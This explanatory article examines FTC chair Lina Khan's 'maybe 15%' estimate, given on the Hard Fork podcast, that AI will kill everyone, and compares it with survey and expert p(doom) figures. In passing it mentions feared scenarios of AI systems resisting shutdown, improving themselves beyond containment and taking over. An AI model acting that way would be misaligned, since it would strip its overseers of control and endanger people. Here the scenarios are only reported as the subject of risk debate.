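# Lina Khan's 15 Percent Estimate of AI Catastrophe on the Hard Fork Podcast (November 2023)

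## Lina Khan, the FTC and the p(doom) question in 2023

In November 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the hosts of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that she put the chance of artificial intelligence killing everyone at maybe 15 percent. AI researchers call this kind of estimate a "p(doom)", meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most people who had publicly given one by then were executives and researchers in the field. Khan was a regulator who enforced competition and consumer protection law, and she had spent the year talking about AI as a source of fraud, discrimination, lost privacy and concentrated market power.

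### Khan and her agency

Khan made her name in 2017, when she published "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" as a student at Yale Law School. The article dealt with antitrust law, which prohibits monopolisation, anticompetitive mergers and collusion between competitors. According to *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*, an account by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research of a talk she gave there, the article laid the groundwork for her later approach to enforcement. Under that approach, enforcers should look beyond consumer prices to how a company's practices affect product quality and wider social values. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, reports that this school of thought is nicknamed "hipster antitrust" and describes its interest in how markets keep a few large firms on top.

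According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Is Antitrust Policy Good for Innovation?*, she later worked as counsel to the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee and taught at Columbia Law School. On 15 June 2021 she took office as the youngest chair in the FTC's history. Amazon and Meta soon asked her to stand aside from any antitrust investigation of them because they did not regard her as impartial. By late 2023 her record in court was mixed. The agency had failed to stop Meta from buying a virtual reality developer and Microsoft from buying the games company Activision, and in September 2023 it had joined 17 states in suing Amazon.

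The FTC (2025) describes its legal powers in a memo it revised after Khan's time as chair, though the underlying statutes are mostly decades old. The agency can act against mergers that may substantially lessen competition and against "unfair methods of competition", a category in Section 5 of the FTC Act that covers more conduct than the older antitrust statutes. Section 5 also bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

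Cases usually start with a confidential investigation. Staff can demand documents and testimony, and can use a "civil investigative demand" to make a company write reports or answer questions as well. Section 6(b) of the Act also lets the commission order companies to supply information for a study that has no enforcement purpose. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. The company may fight it before an administrative law judge, then before the full commission and a federal appeals court. It may instead settle by signing a consent agreement, which means accepting an order without admitting liability. The commission takes public comment for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. Once an order is final, the company faces a civil penalty for each breach. The commission can also ask a court for an injunction,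 and it can write rules against unfair or deceptive practices that it has reason to believe are prevalent.

None of this gives the FTC a general mandate over AI safety. The memo lists no power to license AI models, test them before release or judge whether a system might escape human control. The agency can act against an AI company for its conduct in a market, such as a false claim about a product, a practice that injures customers, a merger or an exclusionary deal. It does not always have to wait for the damage, because it can seek an injunction against a company that "is about to violate" the law. But penalties and compensation come afterwards, so they are of little use against a catastrophe that kills everyone. Khan thought her tools were too weak even for ordinary fraud. The Supreme Court had limited the agency's power to recover money for consumers in 2021, and SIEPR reports that at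 Stanford she asked Congress to restore it.

### From forum shorthand to interview question

The "p" in p(doom) stands for probability. The term presumably first appeared on 25 May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, the discussion forum of the rationalists, a movement of people who try to reason explicitly about probability and who took an early interest in the dangers of AI. Tim Tyler, a sceptical programmer, wondered in the comment why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested that attention-seeking might be part of the answer, and pointed to the probability of 0.5 that the British astronomer Martin Rees had given in *Our Final Century*. Tyler used "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause. Rationalists and AI researchers later settled on p(doom) as shorthand for the probability of catastrophe from AI.

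People who use the term p(doom) have never agreed on what counts as doom. In July 2023 ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) explained p(doom) to Australian readers as one's best guess at the likelihood that AI ultimately turns on humanity, whether by its own volition or because somebody deploys it against us. The same month, Eisikovits (2023), in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, defined it as the probability of "a large-scale catastrophe" brought about by AI, which most people could survive. The meaning was no more precise three years later, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called doom a catch-all that covers people using AI to build biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that resist being shut down, and AI that improves itself faster than anyone can contain. Someone who worries mainly about the first of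 these and someone who worries only about the last can give the same percentage and agree on very little. Many users of the term mean existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but a speaker who offers a number in conversation seldom says so or gives a time frame.

The term spread beyond the forums in 2023. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor to the model behind the original ChatGPT. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that such models use, left Google and began warning publicly about where the technology was going. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declare in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and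 Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and more than 100 professors of AI. They put no number on the risk. The sponsors explained in an accompanying text that they kept the statement short because people still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme dangers, and they wanted to make that easier.

The subject does seem to have become easier to discuss. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. Reporters asked the White House press secretary about it, who replied that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. By July, Eisikovits noted, executives and safety researchers had been offering their p(doom) for months, and ABC News found AI experts asking one another the question,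 half as a joke. Interviewers began asking it too, and a public official who talked about AI in the autumn of 2023 could expect to hear some version of it.

Many people thought the question was a distraction. Critics of the statement, some of them at Human Rights Watch, wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms instead of speculative ones. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, objected to hearing about the danger from people who had invested billions in the companies building AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. Eisikovits, a philosopher at UMass Boston, went further than most critics and called the catastrophic fears science fiction. He argued that AI at the time carried out specific tasks, could not form and pursue the chain of goals a takeover would need, and had no independent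 access to critical infrastructure. He accepted that deepfakes, scams and biased decisions about loans and jobs were real problems, but called them big and "hardly cataclysmic". His argument about what AI could do in mid-2023 has held up poorly. By September 2026 Axios was describing "breathtaking leaps in autonomy" and in cyber capability within a single year. His list of real problems, however, was close to the one Khan was working on at the FTC.

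### What Khan had said about AI

Khan's best-known line on the subject dates from April 2023, when the FTC and three other federal bodies, including the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, jointly pledged to apply their existing powers to automated systems. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in the announcement, which also named fraud and discrimination as threats. She used the line repeatedly that year. It answered the complaint that regulators could do nothing about AI until Congress passed new statutes, and the complaint that enforcement would smother a young industry. She also responded to the second by saying that companies must not use "claims of innovation" as cover for breaking the law.

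Khan (2023) gave a fuller account on 3 May, two days after the news of Hinton's departure from Google. Her New York Times opinion essay, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, reasoned from the history of Web 2.0, the generation of online services that Facebook and Google led from the mid-2000s. Those services looked free, but the companies paid for them by tracking their users. The companies protected their position by buying rivals or shutting them out, until a handful of firms held private power over services that people could hardly do without. Khan argued that policy choices had produced this avoidable outcome, and that officials now faced the same kind of choice over AI.

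The first danger Khan listed was concentration. A few companies controlled the cloud services, computing power and large stores of data that any AI start-up needs, and they could use that control to pick winners. She also worried that firms using AI tools to set prices might end up colluding, or might charge each customer a different price. Her next concern was fraud. Chatbots could already write a more convincing message than the average con artist, and combined with faked video and cloned voices they would allow extortion on a massive scale, so the FTC would look at the "upstream firms" that supply the tools as well as at the swindlers. She then listed discrimination, in which a system trained on faulty or biased data shuts people out of jobs or housing, and the loss of privacy when developers train models on personal emails and chats.

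The list does not include extinction or loss of human control over AI. In Fortune the next day, Bove contrasted Khan's essay with warnings that AI might overpower its creators, and wrote that Khan saw concentration as the "much more immediate risk." That ranking was Bove's interpretation, because Khan had written about concentration but not about loss of control.

On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions on AI to the federal government. In section 5.3 he "encouraged" the FTC to consider, as it saw fit, whether to use its existing powers, including rulemaking, to ensure fair competition in AI and to protect consumers and workers from harms that AI might enable (Federal Register, 2023). He told cabinet departments what they "shall" do, often by a set date. The softer verb for the FTC reflects its standing as an independent agency, since Biden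 addressed other independent regulators in the same way. The passage did not extend the agency's remit to catastrophic risk. The order assigned a council of federal data officers to deal with government data that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, in consultation with the departments of defence, commerce, energy and homeland security and the director of national intelligence.

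Khan flew to California that same week for her first visit to Silicon Valley as chair. Hu and Bensinger described the trip for Reuters as an attempt to shed her reputation as a scourge of big technology companies and present herself as a friend of founders. At Stanford on 2 November, Khan (2023), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, disputed an investor's quip that Silicon Valley had succeeded because it was so far from Washington. She cited the government's 1998 case against Microsoft, which she said cleared the way for small firms such as Google. Only the last part of the speech was about AI. The FTC was checking whether companies that control cloud infrastructure and GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI models run, could charge excessive prices or impose coercive terms, and it had set up an Office of Technology to hire data scientists and AI specialists. She said twice that much about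 AI's future was uncertain. In the discussion afterwards, according to SIEPR, she also raised AI-assisted scams and the lack of a clear system of liability for them.

The next day she went to Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and trains start-ups, to speak with its president, Garry Tan, in front of founders and journalists. Y Combinator's *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more* (2023) lists the topics as larger firms buying start-ups, AI regulation and fair competition for newcomers. Hu and Bensinger reported that Khan said the critical inputs to AI "may already be kind of controlled by a handful of companies" and that she wanted to hear from founders what risks they saw.

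Khan's essay and her Stanford text do not mention extinction, and neither Reuters nor Stanford reported her raising it on the trip. This does not show that she thought the danger negligible. She was speaking as the head of an agency about matters on which it could bring cases, and no statute she enforced mentioned human extinction. Her private view of the risk was not on the public record when the *Hard Fork* episode came out on 10 November, a week after the Y Combinator event.

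## The interview and the answer

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, and Casey Newton, a technology journalist, host *Hard Fork*. The interview with Khan was the second of three segments in the episode of 10 November 2023. In the first, Roose demonstrated chatbots he had built with a new OpenAI tool. The third was about a Hong Kong party for fans of the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a line of crypto collectibles, after which more than 20 people reported burning eyes. In the episode notes, The New York Times' *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition* (2023), the newspaper said the interview would cover how the FTC was regulating AI and whether Khan's tactics against big technology companies were working. The notes do not mention extinction, and most of the interview was about other things.

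### "Not my job"

About 35 minutes into the episode, the hosts asked Khan whether she personally worried about the most extreme dangers, naming bioweapons, cyberweapons and AI that improves itself and takes over. The first two involve people deliberately using AI to do enormous harm, while a takeover could happen without anybody wanting it. Khan did not address each danger separately. She said she was grateful that it was "not my job to think about that level of risk", and turned to voice-cloning scams, biased automated decisions and privacy, which were part of her job.

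The hosts had asked about her personal worries, but she answered as head of the FTC. Her reply described the agency accurately, since it had no mandate over catastrophic AI risk, but did not make her own opinion clear. Her gratitude suggests that she considered the subject serious, because someone who thought it was nonsense would have had little to be grateful for, but this is an inference from a polite remark.

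The answer also matters because it is the best evidence of how much work went into the estimate Khan gave some 23 minutes later. She told the hosts that other people were responsible for thinking about this kind of risk, and she did not claim to have studied it.

### Open models and upstream firms

The conversation then turned to subjects closer to her field, including open-weight models, often loosely called open source, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Khan referred to her trip to Silicon Valley, where she had spoken at Y Combinator the week before, and was cautiously optimistic about open models. A competition enforcer has reason to welcome them, because a start-up that can download a capable model does not have to buy access from one of the few companies Khan suspected of controlling the market.

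She made an exception for national security, where she said closed systems might be the right choice. Two of the dangers the hosts had listed, bioweapons and cyberweapons, are national security matters, so this is probably the closest she came to a view on catastrophic risk in the policy part of the interview. The exception concerns who should have access to a model. It doesn't address the hosts' third danger, loss of control, because a developer can lose control of a system even if it keeps the parameters secret.

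As in her May essay, Khan also wanted to place responsibility on the upstream firms that can prevent a harm. With voice cloning, for example, the scammers who use a tool are numerous and hard to find, while the company that supplies it is easy to find and can change the product. Her two positions are slightly in tension, because a developer that has published a model's parameters can no longer withdraw them or monitor how people use them. Any duty on that developer therefore has to take effect before release.

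### The closing exchange

At the very end of the interview, about 58 and a half minutes in, one of the hosts asked Khan for her probability that AI "will kill us all". She answered that she had to stay an optimist on this one and would therefore hedge on the side of lower risk. This would have been a complete answer, although she had not yet given a number.

The hosts immediately asked, "Are you zero?" Khan said she was not, and answered, "Maybe like 15%." The hosts responded with a joke about techno-optimists (people who expect technology to do far more good than harm) in government. Nobody asked how she had arrived at the figure.

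People who quote the exchange tend to leave out the host's follow-up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #38: Let's Make a Deal*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, printed the optimist remark and the 15 percent with an ellipsis in place of the host's prompt. The shortened version makes it look as if Khan volunteered a probability. In the interview, she first tried to answer by calling herself an optimist, and gave the figure when a host pressed her.

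She evidently improvised the number. "Maybe" and "like" both loosen it, and 15 is the sort of round figure people give when they have done no calculation. The prompt may have mattered as well. A speaker who wants to convey "low, but certainly not zero" as a percentage will easily choose 5, 10 or 15, because the scale seems to have so little room between zero and one. A survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied a forecasting tournament on existential risk showed how much the form of a question can matter. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When the researchers went back to the same sample, gave examples of rare events for comparison and asked for odds instead of percentages, the median fell to roughly one in 15 million. Nobody knows how Khan would have answered a question in that form.

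Her remark about hedging is also ambiguous. If she lowered her answer to hedge, her unhedged estimate was higher than 15 percent. But she may only have meant that she sided with the less worried people in the debate, in which case 15 percent was her actual estimate.

### Time frames and conditions

The question was clearer than most of its kind about the outcome, because "kill us all" means extinction. According to the survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally also covers outcomes that people could survive, such as the collapse of civilisation. Calling Khan's answer her p(doom) therefore broadens the question she was asked. If she took the question literally, her p(doom) in the broad sense would be at least 15 percent and might be much higher.

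The interview left the rest of the meaning of p(doom) open. Less than two months after the episode, Isaac King (2024) listed some of the term's meanings in a LessWrong post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*. Some people mean the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, and others mean within 80 to 200 years. Still others mean the probability that we die shortly afterwards if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as a human across the board, or superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite future. The probabilities under these definitions can differ wildly, and so can the reasons people disagree about them. Two people may disagree about whether language models can lead to AGI at all, or about how hard it would be to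 give a superintelligence acceptable goals, without noticing which of these they are arguing about.

Arithmetic shows how much this matters for Khan's 15 percent. If the risk is the same every year, *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For the total risk to be 15 percent, that chance must equal 0.85, so *r* = 1 − 0.85^(1/*n*).

| Period that the 15% covers | Risk in each year | Risk in the first ten years |
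|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.6% | 15% |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 100 years | 0.16% | 1.6% |

Someone who means 15 percent over ten years thinks the coming year is about ten times as dangerous as someone who means 15 percent over a hundred years. If the ten-year risk continued at the same rate for a century, the total risk would be about 80 percent.

The constant rate simplifies the arithmetic, but few people who worry about AI expect the risk to be spread so evenly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of King's post points out that in the classic scenarios, where AI improves very suddenly and one system gains a decisive lead, nearly all the danger falls in the few years after AGI arrives. The length of the period then hardly matters, as long as it includes those years. Khan's answer gave no period, and there is no standard one to assume. The same commenter recalls that the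 philosopher Toby Ord's influential estimates ran to 2100, while another has the impression that most discussions now look ten years ahead or less.

The second omission was a condition. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. Write *C* for the catastrophe and *S* for the event that somebody builds superhuman AI. Then

P(*C*) = P(*C* given *S*) × P(*S*) + P(*C* given not *S*) × P(not *S*).

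Suppose superhuman AI is the only route to catastrophe and has a 50 percent chance of being built. An overall risk of 15 percent then means a 30 percent risk if it is built. If it had only a 20 percent chance of being built, the risk if built would have to be 75 percent. Khan could equally have assumed that superhuman AI would be built, so that her 15 percent was already the conditional risk. With a 50 percent chance of it being built, the overall risk would then be 7.5 percent.

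The hosts' own examples cast doubt on the assumption that only superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe. A group could also cause one by using a weaker AI to design a pathogen. If that route carried a 5 percent risk in a world without superhuman AI, and the odds of superhuman AI were still even, the risk in a world with it would have to be 25 percent, not 30, for the total to stay at 15.

Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that p(doom) doesn't account for what people do about the danger, which a regulator might be expected to care about. The figure might be much lower under effective global regulation than if governments do nothing, and a single number makes the risk look fixed. Khan could have been assuming either that governments would act or that they would not.

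Others can calculate each of these readings from her number, but she chose none of them, and nothing she said on the podcast favours one over another. Specialists have seldom supplied the missing parts either. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) split the probability into four components for their model and wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had yet obtained expert estimates of them.

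### Whether such a number is worth having

King wants people who worry about AI to drop the term altogether, both because it is ambiguous and because he thinks it persuades nobody. Explicit probabilities strike most people as odd, and when one is attached to a claim that already sounds odd, listeners reject both. Campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without centring their argument on a percentage. He would rather get people used to probabilities on harmless subjects ("60% I'll go to the party tonight") and simply tell a general audience that AI is risky.

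King's last complaint is that p(doom) has become a sign of group membership. Worried people celebrate when "someone in power uses their tribal signal", and their opponents dismiss the whole group as doomers. He does not name Khan, but the description fits her, since she headed a federal agency and gave a percentage on a popular podcast. He calls the post "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, and offers no data on how audiences react. The lack of data weakens his points about persuasion but not his point about ambiguity.

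A later LessWrong post, *In partial defence of p(doom)*, defends the number while accepting most of the criticisms of it. The post agrees that the number is of little use between two people who both know the arguments, and that people copy one another's figures, but argues that most conversations are not of that kind. In its example, someone at an AI company who gives a probability below 1 percent has probably not met the arguments, while with someone who says 80 percent it makes sense to go straight to what should be done. Either answer lets the questioner ask "why?", which starts the useful part of the conversation. The author's own estimate is around 80 percent, which may explain the low opinion of people who say less than 1 percent.

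The defence partly applies to Khan's answer. "Maybe like 15%" rules out both a one-in-a-million chance, which "some risk" would have allowed, and near-certain extinction. How much it narrows the range depends on how rough the guess was. Under King's post, one commenter supposes that any p(doom) could be wrong by a factor of ten and concludes that the figures are almost uninformative. Another replies that the factor should apply to the odds. A tenfold error in the odds in either direction around 15 percent gives a range from about 1.7 to 64 percent. That range is very wide, but all of it is above the level at which people usually stop thinking about a danger.

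*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI might bring down civilisation, sets a stricter test, under which a single extinction probability can be informative if its time horizon, its assumptions about how people deploy AI, its evidence and its endpoint are clear. Khan's answer made only the endpoint clear. The interview ended before anyone asked her why, a question that would have brought out some of the rest.

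### An optimist at 15 percent

Khan called herself an optimist and put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 15 percent. The two are consistent in one ordinary sense, because her estimate leaves an 85 percent chance that it won't. She was also optimistic compared with the people in the field who put the risk at 50 percent or more.

Her phrasing suggests yet another sense. She said that she *had to* stay an optimist, which is how people describe an attitude they keep up for the sake of their work or morale, rather than a forecast. Mowshowitz quotes Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, on the same confusion. Elmore finds it weird that "optimist" has come to mean someone who passively hopes that AI will work itself out, and calls herself optimistic that people can stop reckless development. In Elmore's sense, the word describes what a person thinks human effort can achieve,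 which is compatible with almost any estimate of the danger.

Fifteen percent is a large risk, even as an optimist's estimate. No regulator would call a drug or an aircraft with a 15 percent chance of killing its users a good bet. Mowshowitz accepts the figure as a reasonable position for an optimist but points out that it is nearly the risk of Russian roulette, where one loaded chamber in six gives 16.7 percent. Another measure is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. With about eight billion people alive, a 15 percent chance of extinction comes to an expected 1.2 billion deaths, not counting the generations that would never be born.

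Mowshowitz then argues that the number of loaded chambers should hardly change what people do, as long as it is neither zero nor six. That seems too strong, because a government deciding how much growth or medical progress to give up for safety would want to know whether it faced one chamber or five. His point holds for the simpler decision of whether the danger deserves serious attention, and Khan's 15 percent is more than enough to justify that, whichever time frame she had in mind.

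## How the number was received and how it compares

Khan's estimate drew very little attention. Mowshowitz cited it within days, and Roose used it in a column a few weeks later. There is no sign that AI companies, other officials or the antitrust commentators who debated much of Khan's other work noticed it at the time. Timing may partly explain this. A week after the episode, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the fight over his return dominated AI news for the rest of the month.

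### A quiet reception

Mowshowitz quoted the exchange under the heading "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". After comparing the risk to Russian roulette, he proposed a trade in which everyone would agree to act as a sane civilisation would if p(doom) were 15 percent, and would also agree that they were all being optimistic. The proposal was half a joke, but it implies that people with much higher estimates (his own was 70 percent by 2025) don't need to win the dispute about the number if 15 percent already justifies most of what they want. In the same issue he praised Barack Obama for talking about AI with precision, but complained that the former president still didn't notice existential risk, which Khan had acknowledged by giving an estimate.

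On 6 December 2023 Roose published "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", a New York Times column about the habit of asking people for their p(doom), and gave Khan's 15 percent as one of his examples. Khan had given that answer on Roose's own show, so the column is not evidence of how anyone else received it. Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) covered the term the next day, using the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano as its example, and did not mention Khan. The writer described p(doom) as a score out of 100 and gave a personal figure of "maybe 0.05". On that scale 0.05 is one chance in 2,000, but anyone used to probabilities would read it as 5 percent, a hundred times as much.

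People also disagreed about whether an estimate like Khan's made someone a "doomer". In December, Mowshowitz passed on an observation in *AI #41* by Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, that half the people using the word seemed to mean someone above 5 percent and the other half someone above 95 percent. At 15 percent, Khan was a doomer only in the first sense.

A similar estimate got a very different reception in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives and drew more than 110 million views. Axios called the result an online panic, and compared the warning to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of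 aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Khan, by contrast, neither built AI nor was responsible for its safety, and the systems of 2023 were far less capable.

### The number in lists

Khan's figure has since appeared mainly in lists. PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, maintains a *List of p(doom) values* that ranks people from most to least worried and includes other dangers for comparison. Khan comes just below one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette and just above Elon Musk. In May 2026 she was still listed as "head of FTC", more than a year after she had left. Wikipedia's table had her new status right in December 2026 and gave her figure as "c. 15%" with no date. It cites Roose's column for the figure, not the podcast.

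That row does not show that the question was about AI killing everyone, that Khan first tried to answer only by calling herself an optimist, or that she was speaking in 2023. Some other rows have footnotes giving a time frame, which is the next 100 years for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at 99.9 percent or more, and the next ten for Hubinger. Khan's row has no such note. The table's dates can also mislead. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in 2011, but his entry bears a date in May 2025, when an editor looked up the page.

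The research group AI Impacts keeps a more careful list, which records the year of each estimate, the event and any deadline. It includes two 2020 estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put 10 percent on an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20 percent on humanity failing to survive and stay in charge of its future if something more intelligent than people arrives this century. If nearly all of the 10 percent risk comes from such an AI, the two figures imply roughly even odds that one arrives. Khan's entry in this format would have a year and an event but no deadline.

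Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by their reasoning about whether humans can control AI from outside, and flags those who lead AI companies. Khan gave no reasoning that would place her in any of the groups.

### Researchers and forecasters

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one question, it asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4 percent and the median was 5 percent.

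The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 25 and 80 percent. Their mean is 14.4 and their median is 5, as in the real survey. Without the answer of 80, the mean falls to 7.1 and the median stays at 5.

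Khan's estimate of 15 percent was close to the mean answer in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. She can't have copied that figure, because AI Impacts published it two months after the interview. The median answer was 5 percent, a third of hers. The median is the better test of whether an individual stands out, and by that test Khan was more worried than most AI researchers. Even so, between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

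Question wording strongly affects the results of these surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this among their known weaknesses, along with the likelihood that people who expect a lot from AI are overrepresented. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds that every occupation would be fully automated until 2116. The press then simplified the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized January 2024 headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. At least one question behind that figure also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

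AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on a 2024 survey. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a secondary compilation, gives the researchers' figure as 10 percent, with a note that the survey set no date. According to PauseAI, the medians in 2023 already ranged from 5 to 10 percent depending on the question, so the newer figure does not necessarily show a doubling.

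Forecasters have been less worried about extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 percent and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave lower figures. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, reports higher estimates for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62 percent. These figures aren't comparable to Khan's, because a single bad accident could meet that threshold.

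People who work on existential risk are at the other extreme. Before a 2026 summit on the subject, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most people who attend such a summit are already worried, so their median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

### One person, several numbers

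Christiano's estimates from the spring of 2023 show how much an estimate can change when only the definition does. On 3 May 2023, Bove reported in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10 to 20 percent. The same day, a headline in The Independent gave his estimate of "doom" as 50 percent. He had not changed his mind; the 50 percent was his estimate of the chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. According to the footnote in Wikipedia's table, he put about 20 percent on human extinction and about 20 percent on an AI takeover, and the two partly overlap.

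The table lists Christiano at 50 percent and Khan at 15, which makes him look more than three times as worried. But the *Hard Fork* hosts asked about extinction, and Christiano's figure for that is 20 percent, compared with Khan's 15. Even that gap could disappear if Khan's figure allowed for the possibility that nobody builds powerful AI, because Christiano's assumes that someone does.

| Who | When | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition |
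|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | November 2023 | about 15% | AI kills everyone | none given |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 5% median, 14.4% mean | extinction or similar disempowerment | within 100 years |
| Christiano | spring 2023 | about 20% | extinction | as a result of building powerful AI |
| Christiano | spring 2023 | about 50% | irreversibly damaged future | within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
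| Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | extinction | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | October 2026 | 50% | not specified | if superintelligence is built |

Amodei's 25 percent may well include disasters that most people survive, so it does not show that he fears extinction more than Khan did. Hubinger's figure is the lowest individual estimate in the table, but it may be among the most alarming, because a 10 percent risk per decade would total about 65 percent if it continued for a century. Irving's 50 percent and Khan's 15 percent would be consistent if Khan gave superintelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving and saw no other route to extinction.

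Hinton has given two numbers for another reason. His own impression is that the risk is above 50 percent, but he says 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's views into account. Khan hadn't studied the question, so she probably had little besides other people's views to go on.

Wikipedia lists undated estimates of 5 percent for Newton and 5 to 15 percent for Roose, the hosts who pressed Khan for a number. If they held those views in November 2023, Khan was at least as worried as they were, though she described herself as an optimist.

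### Was she the first regulator to give a number?

Wikipedia and PauseAI both identify Christiano by his later job at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He joined it in 2024, so he made his 2023 estimates as a private researcher. He became a director of OpenAI in September 2026, so his old estimates could now appear under that title too. Irving worked at the US institute's British counterpart, but Wikipedia already described that job in the past tense when he gave his 50 percent estimate. Musk was also a private citizen when he put the risk at up to 20 percent in 2024. He joined the Trump administration the following year.

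Khan is therefore the only person on either list who was running a government agency when giving a figure. She was plausibly the first senior regulator to give one, but the lists aren't proof. Volunteers and campaigners compile them from interviews and social media posts, mostly in English, and could easily miss an official who answered the question at a hearing in Seoul or Brussels. Nobody had been asking officials systematically either. Nearly three years after Khan's interview, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) described a survey that covered the risk of losing control of advanced AI as the first of its kind.

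### How much to read into the answer

Without such a survey from 2023, Khan's answer is weak evidence that senior officials in general were concerned about extinction. It shows that one of them was, in the sense that she wouldn't call the risk zero. It also shows that the head of a federal agency could say so on a popular podcast without visible consequences, although that may only mean that few people noticed.

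Khan probably took the danger seriously, had no estimate of her own, and gave a number close to those she had heard. By 2023, Christiano's estimate of 10 to 20 percent had been in the news, and Yoshua Bengio had said 20 percent. Politeness towards two hosts with a stock question might explain why she gave a number, but not why it was so high. Once she had said that she was not at zero, 1 percent would have satisfied them and sounded much more optimistic.

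Under Mowshowitz's trade, even a borrowed number is a reason to act. A reader of AI Snake Oil, a newsletter sceptical of claims about AI, discussed a more cautious rule, under which governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader accepted the rule but wanted to add that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. Khan's answer strengthens the case for that addition, because a government can hardly plan only for a negligible risk when one of its agency heads puts it at 15 percent.

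Another commenter there raised the harder problem that a policymaker needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk. A rule that cut the chance of extinction from 15 to 14 percent would save 80 million lives in expectation and be worth an enormous cost, but one that had no effect would be worth nothing, however high the risk. Policymakers could not tell from Khan's estimate which measures would reduce the risk.

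## What the FTC did and what Khan has said since

Khan led the FTC for another 14 months after the podcast. The agency studied the deals between cloud companies and AI developers, sued businesses that lied about AI products, and publicly supported open models. None of this work was aimed at catastrophic risk.

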